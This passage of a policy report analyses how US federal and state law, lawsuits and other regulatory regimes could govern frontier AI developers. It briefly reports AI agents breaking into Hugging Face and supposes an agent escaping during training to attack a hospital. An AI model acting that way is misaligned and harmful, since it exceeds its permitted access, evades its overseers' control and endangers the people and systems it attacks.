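Congress passed a second law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), to make some reports mandatory. Under rules CISA proposed in April 2024, an operator would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident after reasonably believing it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

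The duty had not started by mid-November 2026. CISA missed its September target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on November 11. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review. Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most operators, although other laws already require some reports.

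Companies have complained about duplicate reporting. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Under the proposal, a report to another federal agency can replace one to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement, but a report to a state cannot. A New York hospital would therefore have to report an incident to both CISA and the state health department within 72 hours, and might later have to report stolen patient records under HIPAA.

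These reports may contain little information about frontier models. A hospital can describe how its computers failed but will rarely know which model, if any, the intruder used. The developer may see suspicious requests without knowing whether an attack succeeded. Under the state frontier laws, developers send their incident reports to state offices, while CIRCIA reports would go to CISA. Someone would have to compare the two sets to find a model that attackers were using across the country.

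### A warning for a small utility

If a developer finds that its new model can break into a common type of pump controller, no state frontier law requires it to tell city water departments. A transparency report might mention the model's cyber skills, but in a department that serves 3,000 people and has no cybersecurity staff, the manager would have to find the report, understand it and know which controller the plant uses.

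Federal officials might learn of the problem earlier through voluntary testing of the model before release. They could then suggest partners for early access. The controller's manufacturer would be a better partner than the utility because it could write one fix for every plant that uses its product, whereas the utility could do little with an advanced model.

The Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse could pass on such a warning. It brings together companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies to find and fix software flaws quickly. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the clearinghouse depends on the protections of the 2015 sharing act. The act would cover information about a specific flaw in the controller, but it might not cover a general statement that a model has become better at hacking.

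CISA and the EPA can also send alerts, as can WaterISAC, a membership organization that shares security information among water utilities. None of them can make the city install the fix. The 2018 water law would not apply because the system serves fewer than 3,300 people. The proposed CIRCIA rule used the same cutoff for water systems, so the city would probably not have to report a successful attack either. CISA could not subpoena even a larger city utility that failed to report, because CIRCIA exempts state and local governments from that power.

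Customers would pay for most of the defense through their water bills, and small systems have fewer people to share the cost. If basic protection cost $50,000 a year, a utility with 1,000 households would have to charge each one $50. A utility with 100,000 households could spend ten times as much and charge each one only $5.

Other support is limited or temporary. States can lend federal drinking water funds for security improvements, and CISA has offered free scans for weaknesses visible from the internet. Congress provided $1 billion for state and local cybersecurity over four years, ending in 2025. None of the three state frontier laws requires developers to help pay for utilities' defenses. Large developers in New York and Illinois already pay toward their own oversight, so a legislature could add a charge for protecting small utilities. It would have to decide how much of the risk comes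 from AI and how much from old equipment and unchanged passwords.

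## State attorneys general, private suits and general law

A court can impose duties on a frontier developer even if no legislature has passed a law on AI, because general law on deception, carelessness and harm to the public applies to every company. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states the principle as "no law has an AI exemption". In 2026, nine states and a group of nonprofits asked judges to use general law to control how developers build new models.

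### How general law sets a norm

Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises a model as safe for teenagers, knowing that it isn't, may violate that ban, and the attorney general can sue. California's unfair competition law is broader because it also covers any business practice that violates another law, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce the rule against public nuisances, for example.

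A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and make a $5 billion accident one percentage point less likely. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $50 million, so a jury could find the developer negligent for skipping it. Other developers would then have a reason to do the same testing.

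A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or clean water. Courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. A nuisance claim over a chatbot could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another.

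A plaintiff who wins may receive damages, an injunction or both. Damages compensate for past harm. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI for negligence and wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT caused his suicide, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that loses such a case must pay, but it can decide that paying is cheaper than changing its model.

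An injunction orders a company to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue a temporary one before trial and can fine a company that disobeys. When an injunction covers how a developer trains models, the judge does much of the work that the frontier laws divide among legislatures and agencies, including writing the standard and penalising violations.

### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1. Prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence and collected data from children under 13. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence, defective design,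 failure to warn and public nuisance.

Florida wants damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A thousand violations would cost OpenAI at most $10 million in penalties. If the court counted one violation for each of a million Florida users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

OpenAI had already denied responsibility for the shooting, calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. She reasoned that the state's consumer claims belong in state court even though they rely partly on violations of a federal children's privacy law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

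On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Five of his six requests concern ChatGPT, including requests to bar minors in Florida from using it and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety. The sixth would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's argument that AI leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

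OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause weakens Florida's claim of an emergency but doesn't end the dispute, because OpenAI can resume training whenever it chooses. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

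The June complaint did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models, so OpenAI could object that a temporary order should protect only what the plaintiff might win at trial. Florida could respond by citing its general request for "other and further relief" or by amending the complaint.

### The October and November suits

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. According to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, they allege that the company misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless the company can make sure that such systems are aligned with human values.

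Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, and so is Uthmeier. Despite President Trump's campaign against state AI laws, officials from his own party have asked for orders much stricter than anything in California's TFAIA.

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Whether the protections work matters more for an injunction than for damages, because a court may see less need for an order if the company has fixed the problem. The eight cases are at an early stage, and none has gone to trial.

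In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

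CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the nonprofits' central allegation that "there is no reliable method to control" these systems. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of early December, the case had just begun.

### Who may sue

A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. State attorneys general can usually meet this requirement easily because consumer protection statutes generally let them sue on the public's behalf without showing that the violation injured the state itself.

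Nonprofits face a harder test because, since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. The nonprofits will need evidence of work they did in response to the companies' conduct, apart from preparing the lawsuit.

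The same groups would probably fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by researching and opposing a policy.

### Harm that has not happened

Negligence law usually requires an actual injury, so it cannot easily stop a model that nobody has trained yet. Nuisance law more readily allows courts to act before harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site and dig up the waste, although the state had permitted the site and the feared disaster had not happened. Experts had testified that the ground could sink into an old coal mine and that the chemicals could leak or explode. The court required a high probability of harm. One justice would have accepted a lower probability if the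 harm would be severe, a standard that would help plaintiffs suing over AI.

The AI plaintiffs can cite real incidents, including OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. They can also quote company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. But that estimate covers the whole technology and doesn't show that a particular company's next model will probably cause a disaster. The Wilsonville judges, by contrast, could examine one site and its soil. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports skepticism among lawyers about suing before a disaster happens.

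Florida argues that its consumer protection act does not require proof of irreparable harm, which courts normally demand before issuing a temporary injunction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the state says it must show only a "clear legal right" to relief, through likely success in the case. If the judge agrees, Florida could qualify for an injunction by showing that OpenAI probably deceived consumers. That showing would justify an order to correct the advertising, but it would be a much weaker reason to stop OpenAI from training a model it has not advertised.

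### A judge in charge of training

A 2025 federal suit sought to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI showed that it was safe. OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* gives the plaintiff's account. Taken literally, OpenAI's argument is too broad, because courts routinely decide whether a product is defective or an advertisement is false.

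The objection that courts are poorly suited to regulating AI has more force against an order that controls training. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and land trusts asked federal judges to cap power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given the task to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it added that judges lack an agency's scientific and technical resources. No agency has comparable authority over frontier models, so a judge who refuses to act may leave the companies to manage the danger themselves. But a judge who did act would still hear from experts chosen by the parties and have no technical staff to check their claims.

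Judges have managed complicated industries before. Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, oversaw the breakup of the telephone company AT&T and supervised its former local companies for more than a decade. A judge can also appoint an expert monitor. Florida's request for independent approval would work similarly, but someone would still have to choose the approver and decide what a model must do to pass.

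The eight states' request is harder to turn into an injunction. A company must be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do, but engineers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. A judge could more easily enforce a specific rule, such as one requiring OpenAI to cut off internet access for agents in training and report every breach within 24 hours.

### When federal approval bars a state claim

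Both main House proposals would preserve generally applicable laws. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show why such a provision may not settle whether those laws still apply.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery, and he sued Medtronic, its maker, for negligence and defective design. The FDA had approved the catheter after a detailed review, and Medtronic needed further approval for any design change that affected safety. Federal law barred states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Riegel, reasoning that a jury verdict imposes a requirement just as a statute does.

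In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Court voted six to three to uphold a jury award against a drug company whose label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with the company's anti-nausea drug, and the jury found the drug's warning inadequate. The Court reasoned that the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and that Congress had passed no express preemption clause for prescription drugs.

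The FRONTIER Act has features of the laws at issue in both *Riegel* and *Wyeth*. Section 9(b) bars state requirements on certain subjects, and under *Riegel* those requirements could include duties that courts impose. But the savings clause protects general law, and the bill does not require federal approval of a model's design. A developer with a favorable assessment from an independent verification organization could still add safeguards, much as Wyeth could add a warning. The Act would therefore probably not preempt a claim like the Raines'.

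Florida's request for a court order requiring outside approval before development is more vulnerable to preemption. The request relies on general law, but the order would impose the kind of outside check that section 9(b) bars states from imposing. If the savings clause protected the order, an attorney general could obtain from a judge an audit requirement that the state's legislature could not enact.

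The nonprofits' request to halt development might fit the bill's wording better, even though it is more drastic, because a halt involves no audit, disclosure or incident report. The companies could argue that a halt conflicts with the commerce secretary's emergency powers under section 8. As in *Geier*, a savings clause would not necessarily defeat that argument.

State judges would probably be the first to decide these questions in suits by attorneys general. A company's argument that federal law overrides a state claim is ordinarily a defense, and a defense alone is not enough to move a case to federal court.

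### One state's order and a national model

If the Highlands County judge grants Florida's sixth request in full, it is unclear whether the order would apply to OpenAI training its next model in Texas. The Florida statute behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would have force elsewhere. Florida could reply that a court with authority over a company can sometimes order it to act outside the state. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) restricted federal courts' power to issue nationwide injunctions, but it does not bind state judges.

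OpenAI would have strong objections. It is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so a Florida court has authority over it only for claims connected with Florida. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states. OpenAI could argue that Florida likewise cannot punish it in order to change how it trains models in Texas, where training without outside approval is lawful.

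The judge could avoid most of these objections by barring OpenAI from offering Floridians any new model that lacked approval. OpenAI could then get approval or withhold the model from Florida, which has about 7 percent of the U.S. population. The order would protect Floridians from a new chatbot's bad advice, but not from an agent that escaped during training in Texas and attacked a hospital in Miami.

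Courts have already dealt with harm that crosses state lines in pollution cases. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia sued in the Supreme Court, which belonged to neither state, and the Court agreed to restrain Tennessee smelters whose fumes were killing Georgia's forests. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Court let Vermont landowners sue a New York mill for polluting Lake Champlain, but only under New York's nuisance law, because a mill could not follow every neighboring state's standard at once. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, letting people in any state sue under the law of the state where the developer trains its models or has its headquarters.

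The San Francisco court is better placed than a Florida court to issue a broad order. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in the city, and Google and Meta are headquartered nearby, so the judge would be regulating local companies' decisions. SpaceX is based in Texas and could raise some of the objections that OpenAI has in Florida.

Orders from different states could also conflict. An Iowa judge might order OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT so that it stops encouraging self-harm, while the Florida order forbids new training until an approver signs off. Neither court outranks the other, and an appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court on a federal question could take years.

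A settlement could avoid the conflict. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media. OpenAI could likewise accept one set of training rules for all nine states, and it would then have little reason to train a separate model for users elsewhere.

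## How other fields divide the same power, and with what results

American regulators have divided power over nuclear reactors, car exhaust and mortgages for decades, in a different way for each, and the European Union has divided power over AI itself. Each arrangement gives some idea of how a similar split might work for frontier models.

### Nuclear power

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and own reactors under federal licenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licenses and has sole control over radiation safety. States kept their older powers over electricity, including whether a new plant is needed, where it goes and what customers pay. Either government can therefore stop a reactor, but only the NRC can do so on safety grounds.

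In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), two utilities argued that California's ban on new reactors was really a safety rule. The Supreme Court explained that Congress had barred states from regulating nuclear safety, apart from a few powers it gave back to them. A state safety rule would be invalid even if it agreed with the federal one. But a committee of California's legislature had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The justices accepted this economic rationale and declined to search for the state's true motive. They also found no conflict with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to keep licensing reactors, because a license means that a plant is safe to build, not that it makes economic sense.

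The reason a state gives for a law can therefore decide whether the law survives. Vermont lost a similar case in 2013, when a federal appeals court struck down state laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee plant. The court concluded from the legislative record that lawmakers had been worried about radiation.

Federal control of nuclear safety has not ended private lawsuits. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium, although the state could not have regulated the plant's radiation safety directly.

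Since 1959, Congress has also let the NRC hand over the licensing of certain radioactive materials, such as those that hospitals and factories use, to a state through an agreement between its governor and the NRC's chairman. The NRC must first find the state's program "adequate to protect public health and safety" and compatible with its own, according to NRC guidance. According to the NRC's *Agreement States*, 39 states had signed by September 2020, but the NRC still regulates every commercial and research reactor. The NRC reviews each state's program about every four years.

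A similar division for frontier models would give one federal body all authority over what a model can do and how its developer secures it, while states would keep control over the land and electricity for data centers. States would lose more authority than under the FRONTIER Act, which covers three subjects and might leave a state free to require a working shutdown mechanism. They could not require one if Congress preempted all state regulation of model safety.

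The agreements would be the easiest part to copy. For example, the Commerce Department could check that California's Office of Emergency Services had qualified staff, then let it receive and investigate incident reports under federal rules. The arrangement would be constitutional because the state would be volunteering.

A reactor's fixed location is much harder to reproduce for AI. When a state refuses a reactor, the same people give up its electricity and avoid most of the danger, but a state that refuses a data center remains exposed to models trained elsewhere.

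The nuclear safety record is good. The worst accident at a commercial American plant, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, had little or no measurable effect on public health. It is hard to say how much of this record is due to exclusive federal control, because no state has run a rival system. In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission so that the agency promoting nuclear power no longer regulated its safety. The FRONTIER Act would put a safety regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.

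### Car emissions

In 1967, Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but made an exception for California, which had set its own standards to fight smog in Los Angeles. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each new set of standards. The EPA must grant it unless the agency finds one of the following:

- California was arbitrary in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones;
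- the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- the standards do not give carmakers enough time to comply at reasonable cost, or conflict with federal requirements in some other way.

Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they leave them unchanged and give carmakers two years' notice. They may not adopt rules that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", so a carmaker faces at most two sets of standards, however many states want stricter ones.

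California has often regulated vehicle emissions before the federal government. Its early limits on exhaust helped bring the catalytic converter into use, and federal regulators later adopted several of its standards for the whole country. New cars now emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Better technology and federal rules also contributed to that drop, but California had tested many of the rules before Congress or the EPA had to decide on them.

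California's power to set its own vehicle emissions standards depends on federal officials who may oppose its policy. The EPA refused a waiver for the state's greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew a later waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Carmakers had to plan new vehicles, which take years to design, without knowing which rules would apply.

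In 2025 Congress revoked the EPA waiver, granted in December 2024, that let California require zero-emission vehicles to make up 35 percent of new car sales in model year 2026 and all of them by 2035. It also revoked two waivers on trucks. For all three it used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority in each chamber. The Senate vote on the car waiver was 51 to 44, short of the 60 votes that an ordinary amendment to the Clean Air Act would have needed to overcome a filibuster.

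President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is not a "rule", so Congress could not use the shortcut. Both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had taken that view. The federal government can reply that the review act restricts lawsuits over how Congress uses it, and that both chambers passed the resolutions and the president signed them. No court appears to have restored the waivers by early December 2026.

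In February 2026 the EPA also repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for cars, while the Clean Air Act's general ban on state emission standards for cars remained. It is debatable whether the ban still covers greenhouse gases, but states could be unable to regulate a kind of pollution that the federal government has chosen not to regulate.

A frontier AI law based on the Clean Air Act would set a federal standard and let one state, probably California, go further with federal permission. New York and Illinois could copy California's rules exactly or accept the federal ones. This would make it easier to decide whether a state law with dozens of duties is "more protective" than the federal one, which is a problem with a federal floor. Under the Clean Air Act, California makes that judgment about its standards as a group, subject to limited federal review. A shorter deadline for incident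 reports could then make up for a weaker rule on something else.

Limiting the country to two sets of rules would also suit frontier developers. But carmakers can build different versions of a car for California and Texas, while a frontier developer trains one model for everyone. A waiver for AI would therefore in effect set the national rule, which would give opponents more reason to fight it.

California would also find it harder to show a special need for its own rules. Los Angeles has mountains that trap smog, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is no more dangerous there than in Chicago. Congress would have to choose California for another reason, such as its experience with the TFAIA or the number of developers based there. To prevent the reversals that carmakers have faced, Congress would also have to write the state's right to set its own rules into the statute,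 rather than rely on a waiver that needs renewing.

### Banking and the 2004 override

American banks can choose their main regulator. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, while a bank with a state charter answers to its state and another federal agency. Independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits, were under state law throughout the housing boom of the 2000s.

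Starting with North Carolina in 1999, many states passed laws against predatory lending, meaning loans on terms likely to trap or ruin the borrower. The laws restricted features such as large final payments and penalties for early repayment, and some required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries. The OCC then issued a general rule, effective February 12, 2004, that freed all national banks from most state limits on mortgage terms.

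According to the OCC's *Federal Preemption of State and Local Fair Lending and Mortgage Lending Laws* (2010), the rule left in place state law on contracts, fraud and other wrongs, crime and zoning, as well as state bans on discrimination. The OCC replaced detailed state rules with two broader federal standards. National banks could not make consumer loans based mainly on what they would get by seizing the borrower's property, or use unfair or deceptive practices.

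Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, tested whether this made loans riskier. They matched records of privately securitized mortgages, which lenders had bundled and sold to investors, with federal data on who regulated each lender. Their final sample held about 1.1 million loans from 2002 to 2006. On average, 23 percent of these loans fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

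The study compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strong lending laws, before and after the override. National banks in strong-law states were the only group that the override freed from a strict rule. If their loans worsened more than the independent companies' loans in the same states, the override was a likely cause. The researchers controlled for borrowers' credit scores, house prices and local unemployment, among other things.

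The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinancing, in which a homeowner replaces an old mortgage with a new one. Before the override, the odds of serious delinquency on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in strong-law states than elsewhere. Afterwards they were only 14 percent lower, so the odds in strong-law states relative to other states had risen by about 32 percent (from 0.65 to 0.86). The same measure rose by roughly 10 percent for independent companies, which suggests that local markets were getting worse anyway. After adjusting for that rise (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20), the study attributed a 20 percent increase in the odds to the override.

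The increase was only about 1 percent for adjustable-rate refinancing loans made later in 2004 and zero for those made in 2005 and 2006. Home purchase loans showed no clear effect, possibly because many state laws were weaker there. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), again found a larger rise in default risk among exempted loans but called the results most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing. It describes its findings as "initial evidence", and the exact size of the strongest effect calls for caution because that effect moved from one kind of loan to another.

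The sample also left out loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that had ended before December 2006, including early foreclosures. The method assumes that the gap between the two types of lender would have stayed the same without the override. A program for state attorneys general at Columbia University funded the study, according to Columbia Law School's *James Tierney Says Comptroller of the Currency Can't Rewrite History* (2010). Attorneys general had an interest in the answer, although this does not make the numbers wrong.

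The OCC's head, John Dugan, rejected the broader claim that preemption had caused the crisis. He told the commission investigating it that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only 10 percent of subprime mortgages from 2005 through 2007 (*Statement of John C. Dugan*, Dugan 2010). He said lenders subject to state law had made 72 percent of all non-prime mortgages, a wider group of risky loans. The commission's chair, Phil Angelides, was not persuaded and told the regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands" (Medill 2010).

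Bailey (2014), in *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption*, also argues that preemption did not contribute to the crisis, because it did not apply to state-regulated lenders. She adds that the costs of making national banks follow 50 sets of laws would far outweigh the benefits.

Dugan's figures and the study's can both be right. Suppose national banks made 100 of every 1,000 subprime loans, and 23 of those 100 became seriously delinquent. If the override had raised the odds of delinquency by 20 percent on each loan, about 20 would have become delinquent without it. The override would then account for three of the roughly 230 delinquencies among all 1,000 loans, which is real harm to three households but far from the main cause of a crisis. Dugan's figure is also a national average, so it doesn't show differences between states and years. Ding and colleagues reported that all federally exempted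 lenders, including savings institutions, made 46 percent of high-cost loans in strong-law states by 2007, up from 16 percent in 2004.

The override may also have affected lenders it did not cover. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016) found that national banks made more loans with early repayment penalties after the rule. Where those banks had a large market share, their competitors responded with other risky terms that state laws did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. If the override prompted this response, it also made the comparison group in the Ding study riskier, and the study probably understated the override's effect.

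*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) found that the rule increased annual lending by 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. House prices and employment grew faster, then fell sharply. The extra credit reduced delinquencies during the boom and increased them in the bust, so a regulator judging the override by its first two years could have called it a success.

Congress narrowed the override in 2010. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, federal law generally overrides a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks, is displaced by another federal law, or "prevents or significantly interferes with" a bank's powers. The act also ended the exemption for national banks' subsidiaries. The dispute continued. At the end of 2025, the OCC proposed to override state laws on interest for escrow accounts, which hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance,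 according to Dodd Frank Update's *OCC proposes federal preemption for state laws on escrow accounts* (2026).

Applied to AI, the banking model would be an optional federal license. A developer that registered with the Commerce Department would be exempt from state frontier AI laws, while unregistered competitors would still have to follow them. Some developers would switch regulators to get the lighter rules, as JPMorgan Chase and HSBC did when they moved to national charters after the override. The current House proposals avoid this because they do not let developers choose a regulator.

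The risk that does carry over is that a federal agency displaces detailed state rules before its own rules work. GAAIA's three-year freeze could do this if the Commerce Department were slow to write standards. Ding and colleagues could measure the damage by comparing states because each mortgage belongs to one borrower in one place. Nobody could do the same for frontier AI, because a model is the same in every state and catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to count. Congress could therefore weaken oversight of frontier developers and have no data showing that it had made a mistake.

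### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models, which it does mainly through its AI Office. National authorities in the 27 member countries supervise most uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model behind a product, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

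Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

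The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until a year later. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion for conduct that might bring a $1 million fine in California.

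So far the Commission has mostly issued guidance. In July 2025 it published guidelines on who counts as a model developer, and independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer whose model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure should make a first report within two days. Unless lives are in danger, none of the three American state laws requires a report that quickly.

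The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined any model developer under the AI Act as of early December 2026. It had held that power for only four months, and it must let a company see and respond to its preliminary findings before fining it. In January 2026, the Commission used an older law on large online platforms, which already allowed fines, to open an investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok, over sexualized images of real people.

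Member countries can add few duties of their own, because the EU's AI Act is meant to create one set of rules across the EU. They may still protect workers more strictly and set tighter limits on how police use facial recognition, but for AI models they in effect cannot go beyond the EU's rules.

Both main House proposals draw a similar line between building a model and using it. An American version could also borrow the link between the two levels of government. A state investigating a hospital where an AI system had assigned beds badly could then ask the Commerce Department for the developer's test results, without trying to regulate the model itself.

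The EU's AI Act requires every member country to appoint and equip authorities to enforce it, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. Congress cannot constitutionally give the states such an order, so it would have to pay or persuade them to enforce an American law, or have federal agencies do it.

Most leading AI developers are American, so the EU's main leverage over them is its power to keep their models out of its market. The U.S. government can act directly against their offices, staff and computers, so it could more easily enforce an order to stop training.

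### The four arrangements compared

| | Who sets the standard | Who enforces it | Room for stricter rules | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC for radiation safety; states for need, cost and siting | NRC for reactors; states for some materials, by agreement | None on reactor safety; a state can refuse a plant on economic grounds | Good safety record; some states have blocked new plants |
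| Car emissions | EPA; California with a waiver | EPA; California and the states that copy it | California only; other states may copy its rules exactly | Much cleaner cars; repeated reversals since 2008; waivers revoked in 2025, with a lawsuit over it |
| Banking, 2004–2010 | OCC for national banks; states for independent mortgage companies | OCC; states for the lenders they regulated | None on most mortgage terms of national banks | Riskier refinancing loans in strong-law states; size of the effect and role in the crisis disputed |
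| EU AI Act | EU legislature; Commission guidance and a voluntary code | Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for most uses | Almost none on models; some on work and policing | Most large developers signed the code; no known fine on a model developer |

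## The arguments for national and for state authority

Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms*, an early law review study of the subject, says that a mixture of federal and state AI rules "may or may not be desirable". Supporters of national authority over frontier models mainly cite the benefits of uniform rules, harm that crosses state lines, and the expertise that regulators need. Defenders of state authority argue that states can try out rules and act sooner than Congress. Even a good argument for federal action may not justify a federal ceiling on state rules, because Congress could instead set a floor or just build a capable agency.

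### Uniformity

The technology industry argues that one rulebook would cost less than several. The trade group CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, makes this case. So did Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, in testimony to a House subcommittee. The argument runs:

1. States will place different duties on the same AI models.
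2. Each difference raises developers' costs.
3. The differences add little or no safety.
4. Therefore Congress should set one standard and bar states from asking for more.

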